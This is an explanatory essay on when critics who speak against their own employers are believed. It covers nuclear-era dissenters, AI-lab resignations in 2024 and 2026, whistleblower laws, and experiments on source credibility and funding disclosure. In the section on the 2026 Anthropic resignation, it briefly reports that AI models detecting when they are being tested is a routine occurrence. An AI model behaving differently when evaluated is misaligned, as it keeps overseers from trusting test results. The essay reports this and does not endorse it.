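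Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* reconstructs Gofman and Tamplin's own estimate from that October, which took only a few steps. Federal rules allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rem a year, or about 5 rem by the age of thirty. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the radiation's effect on the body.) Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rem raised the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rem would raise it by 5%. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, so a 5% increase meant 14 more cases per 100,000. Among roughly 100 million people over thirty, that made 14,000 extra cancers a year. They added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive to radiation, for a total of 16,000, though other accounts give 17,000. The later figure of 32,000 came mostly from assuming that half as much radiation would double the cancer rate.

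The 1% figure was the weak point because nobody had measured the effect of such low doses. The two men had extrapolated in a straight line from people who had received about 100 rads or more. AEC staff replied that the two had no new data, only their own reading of existing studies. Calabrese, a critic of the straight-line assumption, suspects that the two men adjusted their assumptions to reach 32,000, but he infers this from the arithmetic and has no document to prove it.

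At first Gofman and Tamplin were fairly moderate. They said they supported nuclear power, admitted that nobody was receiving anything like the permitted dose, and asked the government to cut the limit tenfold. According to *Fallout over Radiation*, a chapter in a history of nuclear regulation, the AEC's own regulatory staff was already proposing a bigger cut. The AEC scientists who attacked the pair seem not to have known about the staff's proposal.

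The AEC's commissioners discussed making Gofman and Tamplin clear their public statements with the agency. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman and Gofman's former teacher, argued against it, and the commissioners decided to let other scientists criticise them instead. But at Livermore, Roger Batzel, an associate director, pressed Tamplin to revise a paper that called for a halt to new plants. In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that the laboratory had transferred eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff. Gofman lost two of his twelve, which he did not consider a reprisal. Batzel blamed a general budget cut and said that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement. According to the history, this explanation is unconvincing because Tamplin's group had suffered far more than others.

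Before the cuts, AEC staff had written a paper weighing the advantages and disadvantages of taking "definitive action" against the two. It listed as an advantage that they would no longer be "AEC scientists", so officials evidently thought that the title helped the two critics. Seaborg warned that firing them would backfire. Livermore punished Tamplin anyway. He had not volunteered for this, and after it nobody could suppose that he was speaking for his employer.

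Their standing among other scientists, however, fell. Gofman said of AEC officials that there was "not a shred of honesty in any one of them", about a week after a congressional committee had blocked the agency's private attempt to tighten its limits. An article in *Science* treated the pair's case respectfully but warned that "verbal overkill" was alienating their peers. The general public was less able than radiation experts to judge the pair's claims, and probably gave more weight to the fact that two men were defying their employer.

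In the summer of 1970 the government asked for an outside review of the radiation limits, largely because of the dispute. The National Academy of Sciences committee that carried it out included Victor Bond, who had called Gofman and Tamplin's dose "fictitious". Its report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972), estimated that if everyone received the permitted dose of 170 millirem a year, between 3,000 and 15,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year, most likely about 6,000. The committee called the limit "unnecessarily high". It also expected nuclear power to add less than about 1 millirem a year. On the same straight-line assumption, 1 millirem a year would cause about 35 deaths a year (6,000 ÷ 170).

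A committee that included one of Gofman and Tamplin's sharpest critics had therefore agreed that the limit was too high. It had also found that the plants the country was building posed a tiny fraction of the danger in the headlines. Gofman and Tamplin's figure of 32,000 counted cancer cases and the committee's 6,000 counted deaths, but that difference explains only part of the gap.

The AEC had by then proposed design targets that would cut the public's exposure to about a hundredth of the old limit. One of its officials denied that this had anything to do with Gofman and Tamplin. *Fallout over Radiation* doubts him, because the agency had to defy its congressional committee and much of the industry. The regulatory staff who wrote the targets had been arguing quietly for stricter limits since before the dispute, and had lost to the same committee a year earlier. Gofman eventually resigned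 and went back to Berkeley after the AEC, according to The Nation, threatened to withdraw $250,000 for his cancer research.

### The resignations of 1976

In February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh quit together as managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed containment. Minor earned $30,000 a year and had been there for sixteen years, according to *Special Report*, an article on that year's California election. The three called in the press and said they would work full time for Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have forced nuclear plants to cut their output unless their owners accepted full liability for accidents and the state legislature confirmed that the plants' safety systems worked.

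Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that nobody doubted the men's sincerity but that their press conference offered no new arguments. Minor said that a serious fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shaken his confidence in certain safety systems. All three were upset by American plans to sell reactors abroad and by India's test of an atomic device. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called reactors and nuclear weapons a danger to "all life on this planet". A well-read person could have reached these conclusions without working at General Electric.

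All three also belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life. They decided in December to resign, and planned the announcement with another member, James Burch, president of a group campaigning for the ballot measure. Time wrote that Burch helped them arrange it "for maximum effect". The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but a company spokesman said they had never raised any broad concern.

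These ties gave little reason to doubt the men's honesty, since the men lost their careers whether or not Burch chose the date. The ties also suggested another explanation for their beliefs, and Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. People who join a movement can notice real defects that their colleagues have got used to, but a listener could no longer assume that the three had changed their minds because of something they saw at work.

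They did have a more specific complaint. Michigan Daily's *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976) reported that Bridenbaugh told Congress that many plants failed federal safety standards and that some should close. One of his concerns was a kind of containment that channels steam from an accident into a pool of water. The water condenses the steam and lowers the pressure, so the building can be smaller. He thought the designers had underestimated the forces on the structure as the steam rushed in.

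Four years earlier, Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC official, had recommended in an internal memo, *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (1972), that the agency discourage such designs because he thought their safety disadvantages outweighed their advantages. Joseph Hendrie, then a colleague and later chairman of the NRC, replied that the idea was attractive but could well mean the end of nuclear power. The agency kept approving the design. Hanauer kept his job and his access, and the public did not hear from him. In the early 1980s, the NRC made the owners of the oldest plants of this type strengthen them. Bridenbaugh would have been harder to dismiss in 1976 if he and his colleagues had begun with the problem of the steam and the pool and discussed the fate of the planet later.

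Robert Pollard, who coordinated the NRC's licensing review of the Indian Point plants north of New York City, took more care over his evidence. He handed in his resignation on January 13, a few minutes before CBS was to interview the agency's chairman, William Anders. Anders learned of it from the interviewer, on film, and ordered an investigation, according to an NRC statement. Pollard told the press that he could not "in conscience remain silent" (CSIT Newsletter, *News, notes, & comment*, 1976). The timing was as theatrical as anything Burch arranged, but *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (Pollard, 1976) began with the agency's own minimum requirements for sealing the pipes that pass through a containment building, which an engineer could compare with the plants without knowing anything about Pollard.

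He also called Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, chairman of the utility that had built it, answered that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public (Time's *Weighing the Evidence*). This was a poor argument, because even a reactor with a 1% chance of disaster each year would have an 89% chance of getting through twelve years without one (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89).

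The four engineers' claims drew far more official attention than Hanauer's memo had. All four soon testified to Congress. On March 25, a working group of the NRC's reactor safety advisers met in public to review their claims, according to an agency transcript. Six days later, the NRC (1976) told a New York congressman that its commissioners and staff had spent "a considerable amount of time" on the charges.

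Proposition 15 lost by two to one on June 8, but the result doesn't show that voters disbelieved the engineers, because the measure was severe and its opponents talked mostly about jobs and electricity bills. PG&E's *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by a utility with a great deal to lose, concluded that voters thought the measure too drastic. GAO's *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome* (1978) found that the federal agency that developed nuclear power also stepped up its exhibits, publications and speeches in California before the vote.

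The three General Electric engineers set up a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, which worked for state governments, foreign governments and opponents of particular plants. They also helped the Union of Concerned Scientists with its 1977 critique of the Rasmussen study, and Pollard joined the Union's staff. All four now made their living by criticizing reactors, and the industry's lawyers could point this out whenever one of them testified. In the inequality, R had grown, but only after the men had accepted C without knowing that clients would appear. Their sacrifice was better evidence for what they said in 1976 than for what they said as consultants ten years later, when their testimony had to rest on the technical work.

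### Advisers who kept their posts

Richard Garwin criticised government programmes for decades but rarely resigned from a post. As a young physicist he had turned the idea of the hydrogen bomb into a working design. He then spent his career at the computer company IBM and advised the government part time, including two terms on the President's Science Advisory Committee. In March 1968 he and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the proposed missile defence system with cheap decoys and other countermeasures. Both men knew classified information about the subject, but they based their argument on physics that any reader could follow.

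In 1969 Garwin chaired a panel that reviewed the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. The panel advised President Nixon to end the programme. The White House kept the report secret and kept asking Congress for money. Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970, using public information and leaving out what the panel had told the President. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, and the White House released the report that August, after citizens sued for it.

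Officials could also use an adviser's silence to support their plans. In 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told senators that he had discussed the revised missile defence plan with Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who directed Stanford's accelerator laboratory. Panofsky then testified that the consultation had been a chance meeting at San Francisco airport, and that he opposed the plan. If he had felt bound to say nothing, his name would have counted in the plan's favour.

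The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel collected episodes like these in *Advice and Dissent*, published in 1974, three years before von Hippel joined the Lewis review of reactor safety. They argued that an adviser's promise of confidentiality should cover real secrets and private conversations with officials, but not the whole subject. They thought advisers should be free to argue in public from public information, and should correct an official who misrepresents their advice. Agencies should also publish the technical parts of advisory reports, so that nobody can claim the backing of a panel that said the opposite.

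The rules suited Garwin unusually well because IBM paid his salary. The government could take away his access and influence, but not his living. Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in early 1973, and historians usually count Garwin's testimony among the reasons. A laboratory employee like Tamplin had much more to lose by following the same rules. Because Garwin risked fairly little, his dissent proved little about his sincerity. Listeners took him seriously because he had served the programme for twenty years, supported some weapons and opposed others, and made arguments that his opponents could check.

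### Kokotajlo's shares

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability, and he refused to sign. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) says that this could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million. Alexander wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, so he is a sympathetic source, but nobody disputes that the money was at stake.

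Vox published the terms that May. OpenAI apologised, dropped them and said it would not take anybody's shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. His decision still suggests he was sincere, because a critic's sincerity shows in what she expects to lose when she decides.

Kokotajlo could prove his complaint about OpenAI's exit agreement, because reporters could read the document and the company couldn't dispute its terms. The agreement also explained why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed. OpenAI gave way on the contract within days. Kokotajlo could not document his larger fear in the same way, and OpenAI went on building the systems he was worried about. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, a figure that rests on his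 own judgment about systems nobody has built yet.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and were not saying so as a "marketing stunt".

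Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but Axios names no sum. The timing is better evidence of his motives than the amount, because someone who mainly wanted attention could have waited two months and had the shares as well.

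Coxon still has a financial tie to the industry because he owns shares in OpenAI. It would be hard to argue that the shares shaped his message, since he attacked OpenAI in the same posts. A more serious objection is that he may have wanted fame. His posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn in 2024 (paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*). That implies about six million views for Leike, which is roughly the most that Coxon could have expected when he decided.

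Coxon documented very little. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He described models that can detect when someone is testing them as a "daily fact" of the work, but Anthropic and others had already reported this behavior. Unlike Pollard, who could cite a numbered rule about pipes, Coxon was mostly reporting what his colleagues believed and predicting what competition would do to them.

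Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

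General Electric had answered its engineers by pointing to hundreds of people in the industry who thought reactors could be safe. Anthropic's leaders mostly endorsed their critic, Coxon, which made his factual claims easier to believe and left him with less opposition. Their support also revived a suspicion he had tried to head off, that such warnings are advertising. Huamani notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Hubinger's agreement is open to that suspicion because he still works at Anthropic. Coxon's statement is much less open to it, but he can no longer see what the company is building. A listener who wants both current knowledge and a speaker with little to gain has to combine the two men's statements.

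Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he believes AI might kill people, and Hubinger's reply is evidence that the belief is common at Anthropic, but none of this shows that AI will do so. Both men may have picked up the belief from the same colleagues, as the San Jose engineers may have from theirs. As a partial check, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The respondents had far less at stake than Coxon, and most knew less about the newest systems.

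### What the law protects

Congress gave nuclear workers legal protection in 1978, two years after the four engineers resigned. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law written for employees of frontier AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create a federal version.

| | Who has protection | What they can report, and to whom | What they can win |
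|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear law of 1978, as amended | Employees of plant owners and contractors, and since 2005 of the NRC and the Department of Energy | Safety violations, to the employer or the government | Their job back, lost pay and damages |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues | A court order against the employer, and legal fees |
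| Grassley's bill, as introduced | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Security flaws, legal violations and serious dangers, to regulators, Congress or managers | Their job back, lost pay and damages |

The nuclear whistleblower law was weak at first. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina, lost her job in 1984 after complaining about radioactive contamination. A judge at the Labor Department found that the company had retaliated, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her case because she had missed the thirty-day filing deadline. In 1990 the Supreme Court let her sue under state law, and in 1992 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days.

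A law like this lowers C, what a critic risks by speaking out. More sincere critics should come forward, but speaking out becomes weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere critic would also risk less. This is usually still an improvement, because a regulator who receives a specific complaint can demand documents and send inspectors, and so depends less on guessing the complainant's motives.

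These laws would have done little for most of the people in this history. They protect employees from punishment, and the engineers of 1976 resigned before anybody could punish them. Tamplin did suffer retaliation, but Congress did not protect employees of contractors like Livermore until 1992. He was also arguing that a legal limit was too high, not reporting that someone had broken it.

SB 53 leaves a similar gap. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably falls outside its definition of a protected employee, since assessing risk was not his job. He warned about what competition might lead two companies to do, and had seen no specific violation to report. He also posted his warning publicly on X, while the law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company. If he had stayed at Anthropic and posted the same words, he would have depended mainly on the company's tolerance.

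## What do experiments and surveys show about money, disclosure and advocacy?

Jacob Coxon had worked at two leading AI companies and given up shares, and his former employer soon agreed with him. Nobody can tell which of these persuaded his readers. The same problem arises in the nuclear disputes, because the critics differed in knowledge, motives and evidence all at once. In an experiment, researchers can send the same message to two groups and change only what each group knows about the sender.

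### The same article from two sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students booklets of four articles on different controversies, each with an author or publication named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some booklets attributed it to Robert Oppenheimer and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

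The net shift in opinion, meaning the share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the share who moved away, was 36% among Oppenheimer's readers and zero among *Pravda*'s. The groups were small, so the 36% amounts to nine people. Over all four topics and 61 students, the net shift was 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz, so poorer understanding doesn't explain the smaller shift for distrusted sources.

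Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in expertise, honesty and nationality, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The experiment also had no neutral source, so Hovland and Weiss noted that they could not tell whether a good reputation had increased persuasion or a bad one had reduced it. On one topic, the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

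The students' own opinions mattered about as much as the source. When they already agreed with an article and trusted its source, they thought its conclusion justified 72% of the time. Disagreeing beforehand lowered that to 50%, and distrusting the source lowered it to 51%. When they both disagreed and distrusted the source, it was 37%. Some people may therefore question a critic's credibility because they dislike her conclusion, and selling her shares won't win them over.

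Four weeks later the gap between the sources had disappeared. The net shift had shrunk to 12% for trusted sources and grown to 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called this a "sleeper effect" and suggested that readers still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. If they were right, opponents who keep mentioning a critic's employer should bring the doubts back by reminding readers of the source.

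### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how persuasive a disreputable speaker, a convicted criminal, would be when he argued against his own interest. He persuaded few people when he argued that courts and prosecutors should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a warning carries the most weight when the person giving it stands to lose by it.

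In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two doubts that listeners may have about a speaker. Listeners may think her background has given her a one-sided view (knowledge bias), or that she knows better but is telling her audience what it wants to hear (reporting bias). The researchers found that a speaker was more persuasive when she took a position that people did not expect from either her background or her audience.

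Resigning reduces suspicion of reporting bias much more than suspicion of knowledge bias, which still applied to Coxon and the engineers who left General Electric.

### What doctors do with a funding statement

Doctors are a more demanding audience than students because they know how to judge a trial's methods and have to decide whether to prescribe the drug. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the trial's rigour and its stated funder: a large drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or nobody named.

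The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials and trusted them more. But among equally rigorous trials, they thought less of the company-funded ones and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Government funding inspired the most confidence, according to a summary from NEJM, the journal that published the experiment. In the company-funded version, the lead author also had a financial tie to the company, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the funding from the effect of that tie.

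Two European experiments found no such discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of 75 real trials, all funded by drug companies and favourable to the drug. A third of the doctors saw no mention of money, a third saw who had funded the trial, and a third saw both the funder and the trial researchers' own ties to the company. Average confidence in the conclusions differed by no more than 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. But they had designed the experiment to detect a large effect, and the margin of error allows for a drop of 1.3 points among doctors who saw both disclosures.

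In the Netherlands, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 psychiatrists judge an invented antipsychotic. Those who read that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.6 out of ten, and those who saw no such statement rated it at 4.8. The same psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of ten, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they didn't apply that belief when they rated this trial.

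The studies may disagree because their designs differ. The doctors in Kesselheim's study each read three summaries with different funding, and the contrast probably drew their attention to the money. The French and Dutch doctors each read only one summary. A critic's industry ties may likewise do little harm to her credibility until someone compares her with a critic who has none.

The Dutch experiment also tested whether readers reward speaking against interest. Half the psychiatrists read that the new drug had beaten an established one, and half read that it had worked no better and had important side effects. They found the disappointing result more credible by 0.8 points, but the gap was no larger when a company had funded the study. The people who listened to the criminal did reward speaking against interest, but a criminal's interest in weak courts is obvious, whereas a funding statement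 at the bottom of a summary is easy to miss. Critics who speak against their own interest may get no credit for it unless the audience can see at once what they stand to lose.

Psychiatrists who had recently met a company's representative also rated the trial 0.6 points more credible than those who hadn't. The visits may have made them more trusting, or psychiatrists who were already more trusting may have been more willing to accept visits.

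### How much suspicion is justified?

Some evidence supports doctors who discount company-funded trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

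The usual checks on a trial's methods did not explain the difference. That makes it more reasonable to discount even a trial that looks rigorous, as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did. A reader can't see whether a company has withheld data, left a failed trial unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. Companies may also test their drugs against weak competitors. Or they may pay only for trials they have good reason to expect will succeed, which would not be a bias.

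A ratio of 1.27 justifies a discount but not dismissal. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and that an independent trial reports success for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of such trials would then report success, and a reader who saw one could be 80% confident that the drug worked. Company-funded trials would report success 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time. Now make the harsh assumption that every one of the extra successes comes from a useless drug. The reader's confidence after a favourable company-funded trial would be

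P(works, given success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.635 ≈ 0.63

Given these starting figures, which are invented, a favourable result from a company should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 63%, while an independent one should raise it to 80%. A biased source can therefore still be informative, and someone who ignores all company-funded research loses that information.

Sharing the cost with other funders may help, though the evidence is only a correlation. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials that companies funded alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those they funded jointly with others. Publishing the full protocol, the plan for how to run the trial, made no such difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a gap that could be chance.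 Doctors tend to cite trials of drugs that succeed, so these percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

### Partners and safeguards

Many researchers can't refuse company money without giving up the work, so it matters whether they can accept it and keep the public's trust. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked Americans online about a planned study of trans fats, which food companies used to soften their products. Participants read that one or more of four partners would carry out the study: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the AEC over emergency cooling. The researchers tested all fifteen combinations.

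The 526 participants used a seven-point scale to rate how fairly the partners would behave, for example whether they would hide unwelcome findings. Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points, and including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41. The university and the government agency made no clear difference. A repeat with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain gave similar results, with a drop of 0.73 for Kellogg's and a gain of 0.27 for the Union. People who expected less fairness were also less willing to use the research when deciding what to eat.

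An independent partner therefore offset less than half of the company's negative effect. In a third experiment, people explained their views in their own words. Of the 120 who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. One wrote that the company's interest would make the results "completely invalid in my eyes". The researchers had picked Kellogg's because students in a pilot study liked it better than similar companies, so people might have judged a less popular sponsor more harshly.

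A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested three promises that a partnership with a company might make: to give the university's scientists sole control over the study's design, interpretation and publication, to have an outside board give advice, or to make all the team's data and analyses public. The table gives the change in expected fairness, again on a seven-point scale. The figures for the promises cover every kind of partnership in the first experiment, but only a university working with Kellogg's in the second.

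| Change to the partnership | First experiment (1,263 people) | Second experiment (1,076 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's joins the university in place of the Union of Concerned Scientists | −1.02 | About −1 |
| University scientists control the study | +0.42 | +0.43 |
| An outside board advises | +0.28 | +0.16 (could be chance) |
| All data are public | +0.17 (could be chance) | +0.72 |

Of the three promises, open data ranked last in the first experiment and first in the second, so the ranking means little. In the second experiment, making one promise raised the average rating by 0.41 points over making none, but two or three did not clearly improve on one. The university never scored above 5.2 when paired with Kellogg's, whatever the combination of promises, but it scored at least 5.5 when paired with the Union of Concerned Scientists, even with no promises.

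The promises were only a few sentences long, and all participants first read that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in such research. A real organisation could explain its rules at greater length and show over time that it follows them. But the researchers had chosen trans fats because few people had strong political feelings about them, and they expected safeguards to have even less effect on a divisive subject. People who see a question as a matter of right and wrong pay little attention to whether the procedure is fair.

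Giving the university's scientists sole control takes editorial control away from the company, so it is a much bigger concession than appointing a board that can only advise. Yet participants gave it only a little more credit, or possibly no more, since the estimates overlap. Critics who negotiate hard for the right to publish may make their work considerably more independent without looking much more so, though they may still want that right for the sake of the work.

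Critics may gain a little credibility by explaining their methods before their results. Besley and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that people more readily discount an unwelcome result if they hear it before learning how it was reached. Parents knew how the St. Louis committee's tooth survey worked years before it reported any strontium.

### Announcing a conflict without removing it

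Disclosure is the easiest response to a conflict of interest because the person can keep both the tie and the job, but it leaves the tie's influence in place. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which advisers helped estimators guess the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and they earned money for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this. The estimators lowered their guesses in response, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

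Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount what they said, or because exaggerating seemed fair after a warning. An AI researcher who begins a talk by listing her shares and grants could feel equally free to exaggerate without noticing it.

Most experts with a conflict of interest probably don't exaggerate on purpose. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's judgments shifted towards the side they were working with, even when those judgments were private and they had a clear incentive to be objective. They seem to have believed what they said. An expert in that position can disclose her employer and speak sincerely but still be wrong in her employer's favour, and she can't correct for a bias she isn't aware of.

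Disclosure can also raise trust when it ought to lower it. The Incidental Economist notes that some studies found patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed financial ties. Patients may take candour as a sign of honesty, which is reasonable, but candour doesn't show whether the payments have affected the prescription.

Listeners who want to adjust for a speaker's conflict of interest need to know how much more likely it makes her to give a false alarm or false reassurance. They can't learn this just from hearing that she owns shares. For drug trials, Lundh and colleagues could estimate this by comparing many sponsored studies with many independent ones, but nobody has such a record for a single critic of a new technology. Disclosure is more useful to listeners who can check the claim or turn to another expert without the tie. It may also help beforehand, if the prospect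 of having to announce an embarrassing payment persuades somebody to refuse it.

### Whether advocacy costs credibility

Linus Pauling and the St. Louis committee disagreed about whether scientists should recommend policies. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues ran an experiment on this question with more than a thousand Americans. Each read a social media post by an invented climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding or described the risks of climate change. In others he called for action in general or backed a particular policy, such as limiting emissions from coal plants.

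Advocacy mostly did not damage the scientist's credibility. It fell in only one version of the experiment, when he called for building more nuclear power plants. People evidently did not object to a scientist having an opinion about policy, though they could object to what he recommended. Calling for nuclear power may have hurt his credibility because many people disliked it, or because they didn't expect a climate scientist to recommend it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The second would be hard to reconcile with the research on speaking against expectation, which suggests that a surprising position should make a speaker more credible.

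The result conflicts with Helen Allison's report that colleagues thought Pauling had lost effectiveness by taking sweeping positions. But her sources were other scientists, who may judge an advocate more harshly than the public does. Pauling also campaigned for years, and a single post can't reproduce the effect of that. Surveys do suggest that the public is fairly tolerant of advocacy by scientists. In the 68-country study by Cologna, Mede and colleagues, a majority wanted scientists to take part in policymaking. But it is easier to agree that scientists in general should do so than to accept a particular scientist's advice to close a power plant or stop training a model.

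For the St. Louis scientists, then, neutrality was probably less necessary for winning over parents than for keeping investigators away and members together.

### From one message to a reputation

Participants in these experiments mostly judged a stranger, a brief description or a single article, on subjects such as drugs, food and climate. Organisations that criticise a technology for years give their audience a record of when they raised the alarm and when they didn't, which the participants never had.

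Such a record can tell a listener a great deal. Suppose she can't decide between two views of an organisation. Either it judges each case on its merits and warns about 30% of the systems it reviews, or it warns about 80% of them whatever it finds. She starts out thinking these equally likely. The organisation then reviews five systems, warns about two and clears three. The chance of that particular sequence is

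careful reviewer: 0.3² × 0.7³ ≈ 0.031

habitual alarmist: 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.005

A careful reviewer is about six times as likely as an alarmist to have produced these three favourable verdicts and two warnings, so the listener should now be about 86% confident that the organisation is a careful reviewer. The figures are invented, but in this example publishing the five verdicts would do more for its credibility than most of the safeguards in the experiments. All of the improvement comes from the favourable verdicts, since warnings alone would have made the organisation look more like an alarmist. Unfortunately, newspapers are much more likely to report the warnings.

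Chan reports in *Enhancing Trust in Science* that in a June 2025 survey of 1,873 American adults, 43% had a great deal of trust in their own doctor, 26% in doctors in general and 19% in the CDC. This fits the idea that people trust those they have dealt with. But patients also leave doctors they don't trust, so experience may not be the whole explanation.

An organisation's reputation also depends on things its staff can't control. In the same survey, 58% of Republicans had little or no trust in the CDC, compared with 24% of Democrats. In the experiments by Besley and colleagues, the agency's name made no clear difference to how fairly people expected a study to proceed, but those experiments took place in 2015, before the pandemic made the agency's advice politically disputed, and they didn't compare Republicans with Democrats. Chan also reports that the share of Americans with great trust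 in science fell from 32% in June 2023 to 8% two years later. The size of that fall is uncertain, because the 8% is hard to reconcile with the June 2025 survey, in which 29% had a great deal of trust in scientists in general.

The sleeper effect, which can let a stranger's argument outlast doubts about its source, is also less likely to help a well-known critic. Hovland and Weiss expected it to fail when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that thinking about the issue brings the speaker to mind. A critic who has been the public face of a cause for ten years can't count on the effect, because her audience will remember who she is and whom she worked for each time the subject comes up.

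## What ties AI safety researchers to the companies they criticise?

Money, jobs and friendships connect many safety researchers to AI companies. On September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, the commentator Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of the company's finances. He mainly targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems to judge whether their makers might lose control of them. Bass (2026) claimed that METR depended on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and that the same money paid for alarming news stories about AI. He wrote, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," and called on Congress to investigate. METR says it has never taken money from an AI company, and its ties to the companies are often weaker than those of other safety researchers.

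### Where the money comes from

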